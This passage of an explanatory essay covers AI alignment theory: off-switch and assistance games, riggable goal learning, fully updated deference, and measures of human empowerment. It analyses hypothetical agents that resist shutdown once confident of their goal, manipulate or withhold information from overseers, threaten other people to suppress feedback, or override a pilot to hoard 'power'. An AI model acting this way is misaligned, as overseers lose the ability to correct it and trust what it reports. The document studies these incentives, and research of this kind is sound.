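But the AI could still steer people by choosing which arguments to explain, even if they understood each one perfectly. If it had some other goal that depended on what people concluded, it would have a reason to choose arguments that served that goal, so the designers would still have to keep people's conclusions out of the rest of its score. They would also need a way to measure understanding that doesn't depend on agreement. This is possible for questions about what a report contains, but much harder for questions such as whether a risk is serious, where an AI could take disagreement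 as a sign that the listener hasn't understood. Byrnes himself remarks that beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI that improves people's understanding will often change what they want, and can often predict how.

#### Allowing short-sighted influence in the open

Another commenter would forbid an AI to optimise for influencing people's beliefs except in certain permitted ways, many of which ignore long-term consequences. For instance, when people ask it a question, it could try to give them an accurate picture of the subject without considering what they will do as a result. If it were helping a company write rules for the AI's own behaviour, it could explain the relevant considerations but not work towards the rules it would prefer. Sometimes it could also act on the expected consequences, provided it did so openly and without much optimisation pressure. If it thought a rule would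 turn out badly, it could leave a note explaining why, but not frame the discussion to get a different rule.

This rule would preserve much of the value of ordinary advice, which gives clear answers to the questions people ask. Openness also gives the overseer some protection, because she knows what the AI is arguing for and can discount its arguments accordingly. But the rule provides less of what Byrnes wants, which is an adviser that notices a confusion nobody has asked about and works on it for as long as necessary. The commenter accepts that short-sighted advice may be worse but argues that it would still help a great deal. Like MONA, the rule leaves the AI free to win approval within a single answer.

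The exception for open, far-sighted influence comes closer to what Byrnes asks for, but it brings back the incentive that indifference was supposed to remove. An AI that cares about the consequences of its note has a reason to make the note as persuasive as possible. The only safeguards are openness and the limit on optimisation pressure, and the commenter doesn't explain how to measure that pressure. An overseer could check whether the AI had declared its aim, but she couldn't easily tell whether it had written twenty versions of the note and chosen the one most likely to sway her.

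Both suggestions also assume that designers can give an AI such a precise aim. Byrnes writes elsewhere in the discussion that, for the brain-like systems he studies, his promising ideas work only for goals that are simple and concrete, or closely tied to people's feelings. Caring whether someone understands an argument but not whether she accepts it is neither simple nor concrete. He declines to say whether language models would have the same difficulty.

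## Agents that learn their goal from the overseer

An indifferent agent has no reason to mislead its overseer or to inform her. An agent that is trying to learn what she wants has a reason not to manipulate her, because it uses her choices as evidence. If it tricks her into approving a plan, it can no longer use her approval to judge whether the plan is good.

Researchers study this idea with assistance games. In these games, a person and an AI are both scored on how good the outcome is for the person, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the best-known example.

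### The off-switch game

An agent has a plan, and its overseer has an off switch. Only the overseer knows what the plan is worth to her. The agent can bypass her and act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent believes that its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

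- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- proposing the plan and waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the overseer stops the plan only when it is bad. If the agent persuaded her to approve the plan even when it is bad, the expected score would fall back to −2. The agent's highest expected score is 6 whether or not it can manipulate her, so the strength of its incentive to do so is zero, even if persuading her takes no effort.

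Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent never loses by deferring to a rational overseer, and that it strictly gains if it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. The overseer's decision acts like free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. This argument applies only if someone presses the switch for a reason. If lightning had an even chance of switching the agent off, waiting with a plan whose expected value is −2 would be worth −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off, which is worth 0.

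### Approval as evidence and approval as the goal

In the off-switch game, the overseer's approval is evidence of the plan's value but doesn't determine it. Suppose the designers had instead counted any plan she approves as worth 10. Proposing the plan honestly would still be worth 6, because she would approve it six times out of ten, but manipulating her into always approving it would now be worth 10, a gain of 4 points for the agent.

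The work by Armstrong and colleagues on riggable learning, where an agent's actions shift which goal it ends up with, also defines the condition that removes this gain. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right goal is a fact about the world that the agent can discover but not change. Formally, it must be possible to write the agent's beliefs about its goal as

P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

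where the sum runs over all the worlds the agent might be in, and the history is everything it has done and seen. The agent's actions affect what it sees, and so which world it thinks it is in, but not which goal belongs to which world. In their example of a child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends, learning is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree. Asking either one then just tells the child which world it is in.

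An agent with a riggable goal will even give up points to rig it. Suppose the mother will say banking and the father medicine, and that asking the mother takes 1 point off the child's score whatever the goal turns out to be. The child still asks her, because a banker gets 9 points after the deduction and a doctor gets only 1. But asking the father would have scored higher by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent whose learning is unriggable never makes this kind of sacrifice.

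They also trained simple agents on a small grid, with money in one square (worth 10 to a banker), a stethoscope in another (worth 1 to a doctor) and a parent to ask in each of two more. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. As long as it didn't ask, its goal stayed half banking and half medicine, so it went straight for the money and scored 4.9 points by that mixed goal. By the doctor's goal, which either parent would have given it, it scored −0.1. In another test, each parent was equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The agent could not shift its goal toward either career on average, but it asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2 points, but the researchers had defined the mother's answer as correct, and by that standard it earned 2.45. An agent whose goal depended only on the mother's answer earned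 5.0.

Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the agent's goal by what would have happened without its influence. An agent that has to maximise whatever goal someone writes on a note an hour from now can write the note itself. If its goal is what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the note. Like a path-specific objective, this approach requires estimating something that never happens. It also makes it harder for people to change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Letting an overseer correct the agent's goal as she goes along gives the agent a reason to influence her.

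### An overseer who makes mistakes

The agent in the off-switch game defers to the overseer because her judgement is better than its own. If she sometimes makes the wrong choice, deferring is worth less. How often she can err before the agent stops deferring depends on how sure it is of its plan. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20 while the agent's confidence varies.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an overseer who never errs | Error rate above which asking no longer pays |
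|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the row where the plan has a 0.6 chance of being good, an agent facing a hopelessly unreliable overseer would switch itself off. In the other rows, it would bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the result in the last row holds generally, because an agent that is certain what the plan is worth has no reason to defer to anyone who might get it wrong. They think the agent is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

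If the designers make the switch tamper-proof, an agent with an incentive to bypass the overseer has an incentive to manipulate her instead. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure of its plan and she errs 10 per cent of the time. Asking her is worth about 8.9 points and persuading her to approve the plan regardless is worth 9.7, so the agent gains 0.8 points by manipulating her. But if a clear explanation cut her error rate to 1 per cent, asking would be worth 9.8 points, more than manipulation. This agent therefore has a reason to explain things well, which an indifferent agent lacks.

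Real people's error rates vary, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the overseer errs mostly when little is at stake. In their model she approves a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 5, she approves the +10 plan 88 per cent of the time and the −20 plan 2 per cent of the time. Deferring in the original example is then still worth 5.1. They also assume that the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that five statistics determine what the agent will do, whatever it believes and however the overseer errs.

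Doubt makes an agent defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that giving it more doubt than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, because it can no longer tell which plans are worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from.

### Once the agent has learned enough

An agent that learns its goal from its overseer becomes more certain of that goal over time, and so moves down the table. The essay *updated deference* argues that the whole approach therefore fails as a way to make an agent accept correction. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

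Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. Suppose the AI has to start again with all three goals equally likely, and that it scores 100 for devoting everything to the right one and nothing for the others. If it guesses, or makes some of each, its expected score is 33. Letting people switch it off and pursue their own wishes is better than that, because they might reach 60, since they know what they want but are less capable than the AI. But the AI could do better still by staying on, watching people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal itself. If watching takes 5 points off its score, it would get 95.

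During the watching period, the AI has a reason not to distort what people reveal about their taste in office supplies, but that reason doesn't extend to their opinion about whether it should stay on. If it can stay on only by talking them out of pressing the switch, it gains 35 points by doing so. It can also resist before it finishes learning, because it can foresee that it will learn.

This would matter little if the AI ended up with the right goal, but what people want may not be on its list of possible goals. Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, replied to Astral Codex Ten that an AI would be certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. He said that if the AI's final goal were 0.1 per cent off, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. He added that "keep observing"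 is itself a plan, and that an AI unsure whether people would allow it should ask. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised the objection, answered that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to settle on a goal far from what they value.

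The off-switch theorem can't settle this dispute, because it assumes that the overseer acts on the same values that the agent is scored on. If the agent has learned a distorted version of her values, then trying to switch it off is a mistake by the agent's score, and it will treat her as it would treat the toddler. The theorem's guarantee holds as long as the agent still considers her actual values a serious possibility. Yudkowsky's objection therefore seems right about shutdown, since people most need the switch when the agent has learned the wrong values. Russell may still be right that learning makes such a failure less likely.

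Keeping the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't easily repair the scheme. If people's behaviour tells it nothing about the right goal, it has no reason to think they would pursue that goal better than it would. If their behaviour is informative, it can learn from them and then take over. Having the agent average over many possible goals, without trying to find the right one, isn't enough either. It would have nothing to finish learning, but as *updated deference* points out, an agent that averages over doubts it can't resolve behaves as if it had a single fixed goal, and can be just as unwilling to accept correction.

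Astral Codex Ten reports the practical objection that nobody knows how to make a modern AI system uncertain about its goal in the required sense. Russell answered that this is true only of deep learning systems, but those include today's language models.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether it has legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

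| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Her best rule is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The expected score is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the expected score to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking the user, even though they want the same thing and she is perfectly rational.

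But the assistant has no reason to deceive her. If it could truthfully tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two combinations that work, and the expected score would rise to 2. The assistant could then always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can always defer to the overseer without loss if it can tell her everything it has observed. The same is true if the agent's information adds nothing to hers. When her information adds nothing to the agent's, she can let it decide everything.

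Between these extremes, giving the overseer more information can make the agent defer less, even though Garber and colleagues prove that extra information never lowers the expected score when both sides play as well as possible. In another version of the example, there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. When the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best assistant always asks, and the expected score is 1 point. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant asks about only one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the expected score rises to 1.33. Taking information away from the agent can also make it defer less, as can letting it send more messages when there are still too few to convey everything.

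In the result most relevant to manipulation, Garber and colleagues show that giving an overseer more information can lower the score if she ignores what the agent's behaviour reveals. The agent may therefore have a reason to keep information from her. Suppose an assistant has one of two tools for repairing a server, only the assistant knows which, and all combinations in the table below are equally likely.

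| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Server X | −5 | +6 |
| Server Y | −5 | +1 |
| Server Z | +5 | +5 |

Tool B always helps, so the assistant uses it without asking and asks only about tool A. If the overseer knows only whether the server is Z, she approves on Z and refuses otherwise, which is right for tool A. If she learns exactly which server it is, she also approves on X, because she averages tool A's −5 with tool B's +6 and overlooks that the assistant asks only when it has tool A. This mistake lowers the expected score from 17/6 to 12/6, so the assistant gains 5/6 of a point by hiding from her whether the server is X or Y. It would gain nothing by hiding this if she inferred from its asking that it had tool A. An agent can therefore have an incentive to hide facts from an overseer whose values it fully shares, merely because she reasons less well than she could.

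These results cover a single decision in which asking doesn't lower the agent's score. Garber and colleagues note that earlier work found free feedback necessary for the original game's main results, and the first table shows why. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of its plan gains only 0.2 points by asking a perfect overseer, so even a short delay could be enough to stop it from asking.

### Learning from one person and manipulating another

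An agent that learns its goal from its own overseer may still have an incentive to manipulate another agent's overseer. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describe a game with two teams, each with one person and one AI. The people say which of two vaccines they prefer, and the AIs then make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. A person's score is θ times the number of type-one doses plus (1 − θ) times the number of type-two doses, where θ, between 0 and 1, is how much she favours type one. One team's AI can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the person on the other team hides her real preference. The threatening AI gains because the other AI then doesn't learn what she wants and behaves differently.

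As a remedy, Ward and colleagues propose the shared value prior, a built-in assumption that all people want similar things. Under this assumption, what the other person says is also evidence about what the agent's own overseer wants, and a threat would destroy that evidence. In the vaccine game, the assumption is that the two people's values of θ differ by less than 1/18.

This number follows from the scores. Making 90 type-one doses gives a person 90θ and making 50 of each gives her 50, so she is better off with the 90 only if θ is above 5/9, which is 1/18 more than one half. Suppose the agent's overseer prefers type one and the other person prefers type two. Then θ is above one half for the overseer and below it for the other person. Their values of θ differ by less than 1/18, so both values are within 1/18 of one half, and both people are better off with 50 of each than with 90 of a single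 type. An agent that hears an honest answer from the other person therefore learns when to make 50 of each, and it does worse if it silences her.

The information is worth at most 5 points in this game (50 minus 90 × 0.5), so an agent that could gain more than that from a threat would still make the threat. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit and several others. The assumption may be false. Some manipulation is informative, since a person's response to a threat reveals what she cares about. An agent that values her answers might also interrogate her to extract as many as possible.

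The protection also wears off as the agent learns. Rohin Shah, commenting on a summary that Ward (2022) posted on the AI Alignment Forum, called the prior a temporary solution at best, because an agent that has learned all it can about its goal may start manipulating people. Ward agreed and suggested that the agent's uncertainty might last longer if people are unsure of their own preferences or change them over time. He wasn't sure he endorsed the prior himself.

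Having more people to learn from doesn't necessarily help. Another commenter on Ward's summary pointed out that an agent may need to observe only a certain number of unmanipulated people to be confident about its own overseer's wishes, and can then manipulate the rest without losing evidence it needs. Ward replied that this creates a social dilemma when many agents learn from the same people, because an agent that manipulates a person spoils the evidence for all the others. He also proved that in the extreme case, where a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes and chooses the behaviour without regard to what she wants, her behaviour reveals nothing about her preferences. An agent loses evidence in this way even if nobody has manipulated her, as long as it can't tell whether someone has.

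## How a person's power can be measured

An agent that learns its goal from its overseer has to work out what she wants, and it may get this wrong. It could instead try to increase her ability to get whatever she wants, which it can do without knowing what that is. To build such an agent, designers need to express this ability as a number that the agent can maximise. Researchers have proposed several measures. Some count outcomes and others count goals, and only some allow for people's mistakes. A bad measure can produce an agent that gets in people's way.

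### Counting the outcomes a person can bring about

The oldest of these measures comes from information theory. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses. This measures an agent's control over its own surroundings, and later researchers applied the idea to people an agent is meant to help.

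Suppose a person has four buttons, and each reliably brings about a different outcome. Anyone who sees the outcome can tell which button she pressed, so her choice puts log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information into the world. The general formula is

empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the person's sequence of actions, S is the state of the world some number of steps later, and H is uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all the ways she could mix her actions. Suppose she has four reliable buttons with different outcomes and presses them equally often. An observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome and has none left after learning which button she pressed, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons do the same thing, it falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If each button works only 70 per cent of the time and otherwise produces one of the other three outcomes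 at random, it falls to 0.64 bits. The influence therefore has to be reliable and perceptible, as *Empowerment – An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) puts it.

The formula doesn't account for goals, so a person choosing between four shades of grey paint has the same 2 bits of power as a person choosing between four careers. The formula also assumes that she fixes her whole sequence of actions in advance and never reacts to what happens along the way.

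The number of steps to look ahead is arbitrary too, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, show that the answer can depend on whether it is odd or even. Suppose a courier drives to one of two towns every morning and returns to the depot every evening. She has 1 bit of empowerment over where she will be at noon on any later day and none over where she will be at midnight, so the answer keeps alternating however far ahead we look. Turner and colleagues also point out that the measure ignores how choices combine over time. A guest who chooses one of two lunches and then gets the matching dinner has 1 bit at lunchtime and 1 bit at dinnertime. So does a guest who chooses each meal separately, although she has four possible combinations instead of two.

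### Estimating empowerment in practice

Channel capacity is hard to compute except in small, simple worlds. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) wanted a measure fast enough to train an assistant while a person was using it. Their program simulates a handful of random action sequences from the current state and calculates the variance of the states where they end. The more spread out the end states, the more power the person is assumed to have. The assistant's reward is the ordinary task reward plus this variance times a weight the designers choose.

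Variance can be a poor guide to the number of options. Someone who can move only to position 0 or position 10 on a line has two options, and the variance of those positions is 25. Someone who can move to any whole number from 0 to 10 has eleven options, but the variance is 10. Random disturbances also spread the end states, so a passenger in a boat drifting in a storm may seem to have a lot of control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut assumes noise that is weak and the same everywhere.

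Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate the information directly with neural networks. They train the networks on records of what people and the assistant did and what happened afterwards. The networks learn to tell the future that really followed a given moment from futures that followed other moments. One version sees the person's action and another does not. Comparing the two gives an estimate of

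log [ P(future | state, person's action) / P(future | state) ]

With four reliable buttons pressed equally often, the outcome has a probability of 1 for someone who knows which button she pressed and ¼ for someone who doesn't. The logarithm of the ratio is 2 bits, as before. The assistant receives this logarithm as its reward at each step. The future state is drawn from a random number of steps ahead, with distant steps less likely, so there is no sharp cut-off in time.

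Myers and colleagues call their measure effective empowerment because it depends on how the person actually behaves. If she presses the first button 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, her effective empowerment is 1.36 bits. If she always presses the first, it is zero. Using actual behaviour makes the measure easy to estimate from data, but it also means that a person with settled habits counts as powerless however many options she has.

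They also proved a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward over her possible goals. High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that every state can be reached and that her goals are spread evenly over all states. The second assumption is strong, since people want very few of the possible arrangements of the world.

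### Averaging over goals

Turner and colleagues measure power by goals instead of information. They draw a goal at random, work out the best score anyone could achieve for it from the current state, and average over many draws:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R gives each state a reward, V* is the highest total reward available from state s, and γ is again the discount factor on later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the starting state's reward, which nobody can change. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

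Suppose that each outcome's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and that the person stays with whichever outcome she picks. With one possible outcome, her POWER is ½, the average of a single draw. With two it is ⅔, the average of the higher of two draws, and with four it is ⅘. Under this measure, the courier has a definite amount of power, and the guest who chooses both meals separately usually has more than the guest who doesn't.

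Turner and colleagues developed POWER to study whether AI agents would seek power, and assumed that the agent follows the best possible plan. This assumption fits people badly. A person at a lottery counter could pick the winning ticket, so by this measure she has the power to win, even though she doesn't know which ticket it is. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows. Their example has five final outcomes, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. An agent acting at random has a POWER of ½, one that knows how to reach only the other three outcomes has ¾, and one that knows everything has ⅚.

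### Power that nobody gets to spend

An agent that simply maximises a person's stored power may never let her use it. Suppose she has a voucher for any one of four trips. She has 2 bits of power while she holds the voucher and none once she has used it. An agent that adds up her power over ten days scores 20 bits if she never travels and 2 bits if she travels after the first day, so it has an incentive to keep her at home.

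Du and colleagues saw something like this in a moon-landing game where an assistant shared the controls with a pilot. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer places to go on holiday, but people wouldn't want an assistant to stop them from having children.

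In the voucher example, the agent counts four trips as open to the person even though it will stop her from taking any of them. A better definition would take the agent's behaviour into account. For each goal in a set, it would measure how well the person would do if she had that goal, given how the agent would respond. Her power is the average over the set. If the agent always stops her from travelling, she fails at all four goals and her power is zero. If it lets her go, she succeeds at whichever goal she has. The agent still has a reason to stop her from doing something that would ruin her chances for most other goals, and whether this outweighs its reason to let her act depends on which goals are in the set.

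This definition also avoids the problem of fully updated deference, at least in its original form. The agent always judges its behaviour against the whole set of goals, so it never settles on one and discards the rest.

But it is unclear what "if she had a different goal" means. A world where people had always valued paperclips instead of love would be so unlike ours that there may be no sensible answer to what the agent would do in it. If her goal changed suddenly and without explanation, the agent could score well by waiting for such a change and then working hard for the new goal, which would not help a real person whose goals stay the same.

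### A measure for people who make mistakes

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) turns this idea into a full set of equations. The agent never observes which goal a person has. It models how she would act for each goal she might have, and it chooses its own behaviour based only on the state of the world, which includes any orders she has given. It therefore can't score well by waiting for her goal to change and then serving the new one.

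A goal is an event, such as being in Lisbon on Friday, and the person either reaches it or doesn't. The set of goals has to be wide enough that whatever happens fulfils at least one of them. Heitzig and Potham then model how she chooses. Some of the time she follows habit, which may reflect social norms. Otherwise she picks action *a* with a probability proportional to

e^(β × her estimate of the chance that *a* achieves her goal)

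The number β stands for her rationality. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β rises, she picks the best action more reliably. If β is 3 and she has two options, one certain to achieve her goal and one certain to fail, she picks the right one 95 per cent of the time.

When she makes her estimate, she assumes the agent will do the worst thing it hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption because of the incentive it creates, not because it's realistic. A person who expects the worst can't use an unlabelled button, so the agent can increase her power by labelling the button and committing to do what the label says.

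The agent then makes its own estimate of the probability V that she would achieve each goal, given how she and everyone else would really behave. Her power W, in bits, is

W = log₂ (sum over goals of V^ζ)

If she can reach any of four goals for certain, W is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so unreliable options count for less. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. The table compares their measure with empowerment and POWER for a person who never chooses wrongly. POWER again uses random rewards between 0 and 1.

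| Situation with four possible outcomes | Empowerment | POWER | W with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button always works | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| Each button works 70% of the time | 0.64 bits | 0.68 | 0.97 bits |
| The same outcome happens whatever she does | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A random outcome happens whatever she does | 0 bits | 0.50 | −2 bits |

Only W differs between the last two rows. An agent that maximises W has a reason to make the world more predictable, even where the person has no control. A person whose fate is fixed may not have more power than one whose fate is random.

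The exponent also makes the agent specialise. Suppose an agent could give her a 50 per cent chance at each of two goals, or a 90 per cent chance at one and 10 per cent at the other. With ζ at 2, the sum of the squared chances is 0.5 for the first option and 0.82 for the second, so the agent prefers to serve one goal well and neglect the other, even though it doesn't know which goal she has. If she has the neglected one, her chance falls from 50 to 10 per cent.

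#### Protecting a person's last choice

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use an objective that falls sharply when anyone has very little. Let X be the sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of goals a person can reach. The agent's reward at each moment is

U = −(sum over people of 1/X^ξ)^η

The agent maximises the total of these rewards over time, discounting later ones. The exponent ξ (xi) sets how strongly it penalises inequality between people, and η (eta) sets how strongly it penalises inequality across time.

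With ξ at 1, two people who each have two options contribute ½ + ½ = 1 to the sum, which the agent tries to keep low. If one of them is left with only one option, her contribution rises to 1. The total then stays above 1 even if the other person gains a million options, so the agent will never make this trade.

The agent would make the trade if enough other people benefited. Three people with two options each contribute a total of 1.5. If one of them loses her choice and the other two get eight options each, the total falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which the agent counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham (2026) work out the general rule in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. When everyone has two options, the agent won't take away one person's last choice for any gain to 2^ξ − 1 or fewer others. Protecting that choice against gains to a thousand people would require a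 ξ of about 10, which would make the agent attend almost only to the least powerful.

#### What the 2026 version changes

The formula for one person's power is the same in both papers, but in the later one Heitzig and Potham derive it from seven conditions. One is that power in two unrelated parts of life should add up. Another is that moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power. Together, the seven conditions imply that power is the logarithm of a sum of terms, each raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1. The condition about moving chances also causes the agent's preference for specialising, so people who object to that preference have a reason to reject the condition.

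In both versions, V shrinks slightly with each step it takes her to reach the goal. The 2025 paper allows only goals that can be fulfilled once, such as being somewhere on a given day. The later version also allows goals that could be fulfilled repeatedly, but counts only the first time she reaches them. It no longer builds in the assumption that people expect the worst from the agent, and instead takes a model of human behaviour as given. The agent still gains from commitments if people think it might do anything it hasn't ruled out. The later version also expresses the combined power of all people over all time in bits, and adds a parameter for how much the agent dislikes uncertainty about the future.

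The two versions also differ on how many times the agent should check an order. Suppose a person orders one of two irreversible actions and makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, both in ordering and in confirming. If she contradicts herself, the agent starts again. With a discount of 1 per cent per step, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89 if the agent obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks her to confirm once and slightly less if it asks twice. Asking once is therefore best, which agrees with the 2026 paper, while the 2025 paper gave two for the same discount and error rate.

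### How many options to offer

Measures that ignore human error can overstate a person's power. An agent could give a person controls for everything, with a million buttons and complete instructions. Her measured empowerment would be enormous because she could in principle do anything, but she would be unable to find the right button and might do great damage by pressing the wrong one.

The measure that Heitzig and Potham propose avoids this because it includes her mistakes. Suppose an agent decides how many options to offer, and each leads for certain to a different goal. With *k* options, the probability that she picks the one she wants is

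V = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Her power is log₂(k × V^ζ). Adding an option increases *k* but reduces V. The two effects balance when e^β + k − 1 = ζk, so the best number of options is

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β at 3 and ζ at 2, this is 19.1, or 19 options in practice.

| Options offered | Chance she picks the one she wants | Empowerment (bits) | W (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.0 | 0.86 |
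| 4 | 87% | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 69% | 3.3 | 2.25 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.2 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.6 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.0 | −1.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 19.9 | −11.3 |

An agent that maximises empowerment would offer her the million buttons, but one that maximises W would rather give her no choice at all (0 bits), and would much rather give her 19 options. It also has a reason to organise the options. If it sorts 100 options into ten groups of ten and lets her choose a group first, her chance of getting the one she wants rises from 17 to 32 per cent and her power rises from 1.5 to 3.4 bits, ignoring the delay from the extra choice.

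This answers the objection as long as the agent's model of her mistakes is accurate. Accuracy matters because the best number of options grows exponentially with β. If the agent thinks her β is 5 when it is 3, it will offer 147 options, and she will have 1.1 bits of power instead of 2.4. Even with an accurate model, she gets the wrong option nearly half the time when offered 19. Offering ten would reduce that to 31 per cent and lose her only 0.15 bits of power. Designers who care more about reliability can raise ζ to 3, which makes the best number nine or ten.

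The model also treats every wrong option as equally harmless, though on a panel with controls for everything, some wrong buttons would be far worse than others. The agent accounts for this only insofar as it foresees how a mistake would reduce people's power later.

### How far ahead to look

Any of these measures needs a time horizon or a discount factor, and the choice affects what the agent does. If a person's goals lose 1 per cent of their value with each day of delay, a goal 69 days away counts half as much as one she can reach today. With ζ at 2, a 69-day delay lowers her power by 2 bits. Suppose an agent can give her four options now or 16 options after a period of training. Before discounting, the 16 options are worth 2 bits more, so the agent prefers the training if it takes less than 69 days. With a discount of 10 per cent a day, the limit is under a week. An assistant that discounted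 this steeply could turn down a university degree because it takes too long, and few people would want that.

A long horizon brings back some of the hoarding problem. Suppose the agent commits itself in advance to honouring the voucher for the four trips after a fixed number of days. Each day of delay lowers her power by 0.029 bits if her goals again lose 1 per cent of their value a day. But she has the choice ahead of her only until she takes the trip. An agent that adds up her daily power without discounting does best by making her wait 68 days. The wait is also 68 days if the agent gives extra weight to days of low power, as Heitzig and Potham propose. If the agent discounts her future power by 10 per cent a day, it makes her wait 20 days, and if it cares only about her power today, it honours the voucher as soon as it can.

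Taking the agent's behaviour into account therefore makes the agent delay rather than refuse. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that delaying an irreversible action leaves a person with the power to decide for longer, but argue that the agent will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not reach the goal at all. The length of the delay depends on how patient the designers make the agent compared with the person. An impatient agent would obey promptly, but it would also give less weight to harm to the person's power in the distant future.

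### Which goals to count

The choice of goals can change the result even more. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal in the set is to reach a state from which nothing further is possible, that state gives the most power. Less extreme sets can also give misleading results. Suppose an agent can offer someone either eight careers or 30 flavours of ice cream. If each flavour is a separate goal, the ice cream adds 4.9 bits of power and the careers add only 3. If "having some ice cream" is a single goal, the choice of flavours adds nothing.

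Heitzig and Potham warn that whoever specifies the goals could distort the measure, by mistake or on purpose. They suggest doing without a separate list and counting every possible state of the world as a goal. The measure then depends on how finely the agent's model divides up the world. Suppose a person can reliably choose any of four outcomes, and the model also records whether it rains, which it does half the time. There are now eight states, and she can reach each with a probability of only ½. The sum is 8 × ¼ = 2, so her power falls from 2 bits to 1 although nothing has changed for her. This wouldn't matter if every plan lost the same amount, but an agent comparing a walk outdoors with an evening at home would rate the walk lower because the weather is uncertain. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper had rejected single states as goals, partly because the result changes when the model becomes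 more detailed.

Some comparisons depend less on the choice of goals. Turner and colleagues prove that if one position offers a copy of every option available in another, plus others, the first has at least as much POWER for most ways of distributing rewards. "Most" here means at least half of the ways to reshuffle any given distribution among the states. But the result assumes perfect choosers, and the menu example shows that extra options can reduce the power of people who make mistakes. The result also doesn't help when the options differ in kind, as careers and ice cream do.

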